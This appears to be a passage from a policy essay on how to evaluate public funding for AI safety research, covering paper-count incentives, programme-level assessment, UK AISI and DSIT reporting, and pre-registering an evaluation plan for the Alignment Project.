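Many researchers would object to judging funding by counting papers, because it discourages risky work. Suppose a team can either refine a known technique and almost certainly publish four papers, or try a new theory that has a one in ten chance of success and leaves nothing to publish if it fails. If the next grant depends on the number of papers, the team will refine the known technique. The biologists in the HHMI study produced more failures as well as more major successes, and a funder that penalised the failures might have lost the successes too.

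This objection is strong against judging each project by its output, but much weaker against judging a whole programme. The Department of Energy did not monitor how companies spent their first grants, and Howell assessed the scheme years later from existing records. The companies had little reason to chase patents to please an evaluator they didn't know about. A safety funder can do the same by not monitoring individual teams, judging all of them together after several years, and keeping the results out of decisions about any one team's next grant.

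Averages are also a poor measure of a programme whose value comes from rare successes. If one project in 60 produces a method that every developer adopts, the average number of papers per project will barely change. A funder could ask outside experts to pick the five most important results and examine what the grant contributed to each. The experts should also review ten projects chosen at random, because a funder can find five impressive results even in a poor programme.

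Ministers decide which programmes to keep whether or not anyone measures the results, and without evidence they decide on other grounds. Giving AISI an extra £120 million, which AFP linked to concern about security incidents, may well have been the right decision, but it was not based on any finding about which of AISI's activities work. The systemic safety programme seems to have gradually ended without anyone having to argue that it had failed.

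Official reporting does not show whether the funding worked. In its annual report for 2025–26, DSIT (2026) describes AISI mainly by its activity, such as testing more than 30 advanced models and having over 100 technical staff. The department's overview gives only one key indicator for whether people can trust technology, the percentage of adults who recently came across potentially harmful content or behaviour online. That percentage does not measure the effect of AISI's research grants.

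A badly designed evaluation could end a good programme, and even a well-designed one cannot guarantee that the programme survives. With a single round of 101 finalists, the most likely statistical result is inconclusive. The funder should therefore publish its evaluation plan before it makes the awards, including the size of effect the study could detect, so that nobody can later present an inconclusive result as evidence that the programme failed. The evaluation would not need much money, since one per cent of the Alignment Project's £27 million would pay a £90,000-a-year researcher for three years to follow the winners and losers.
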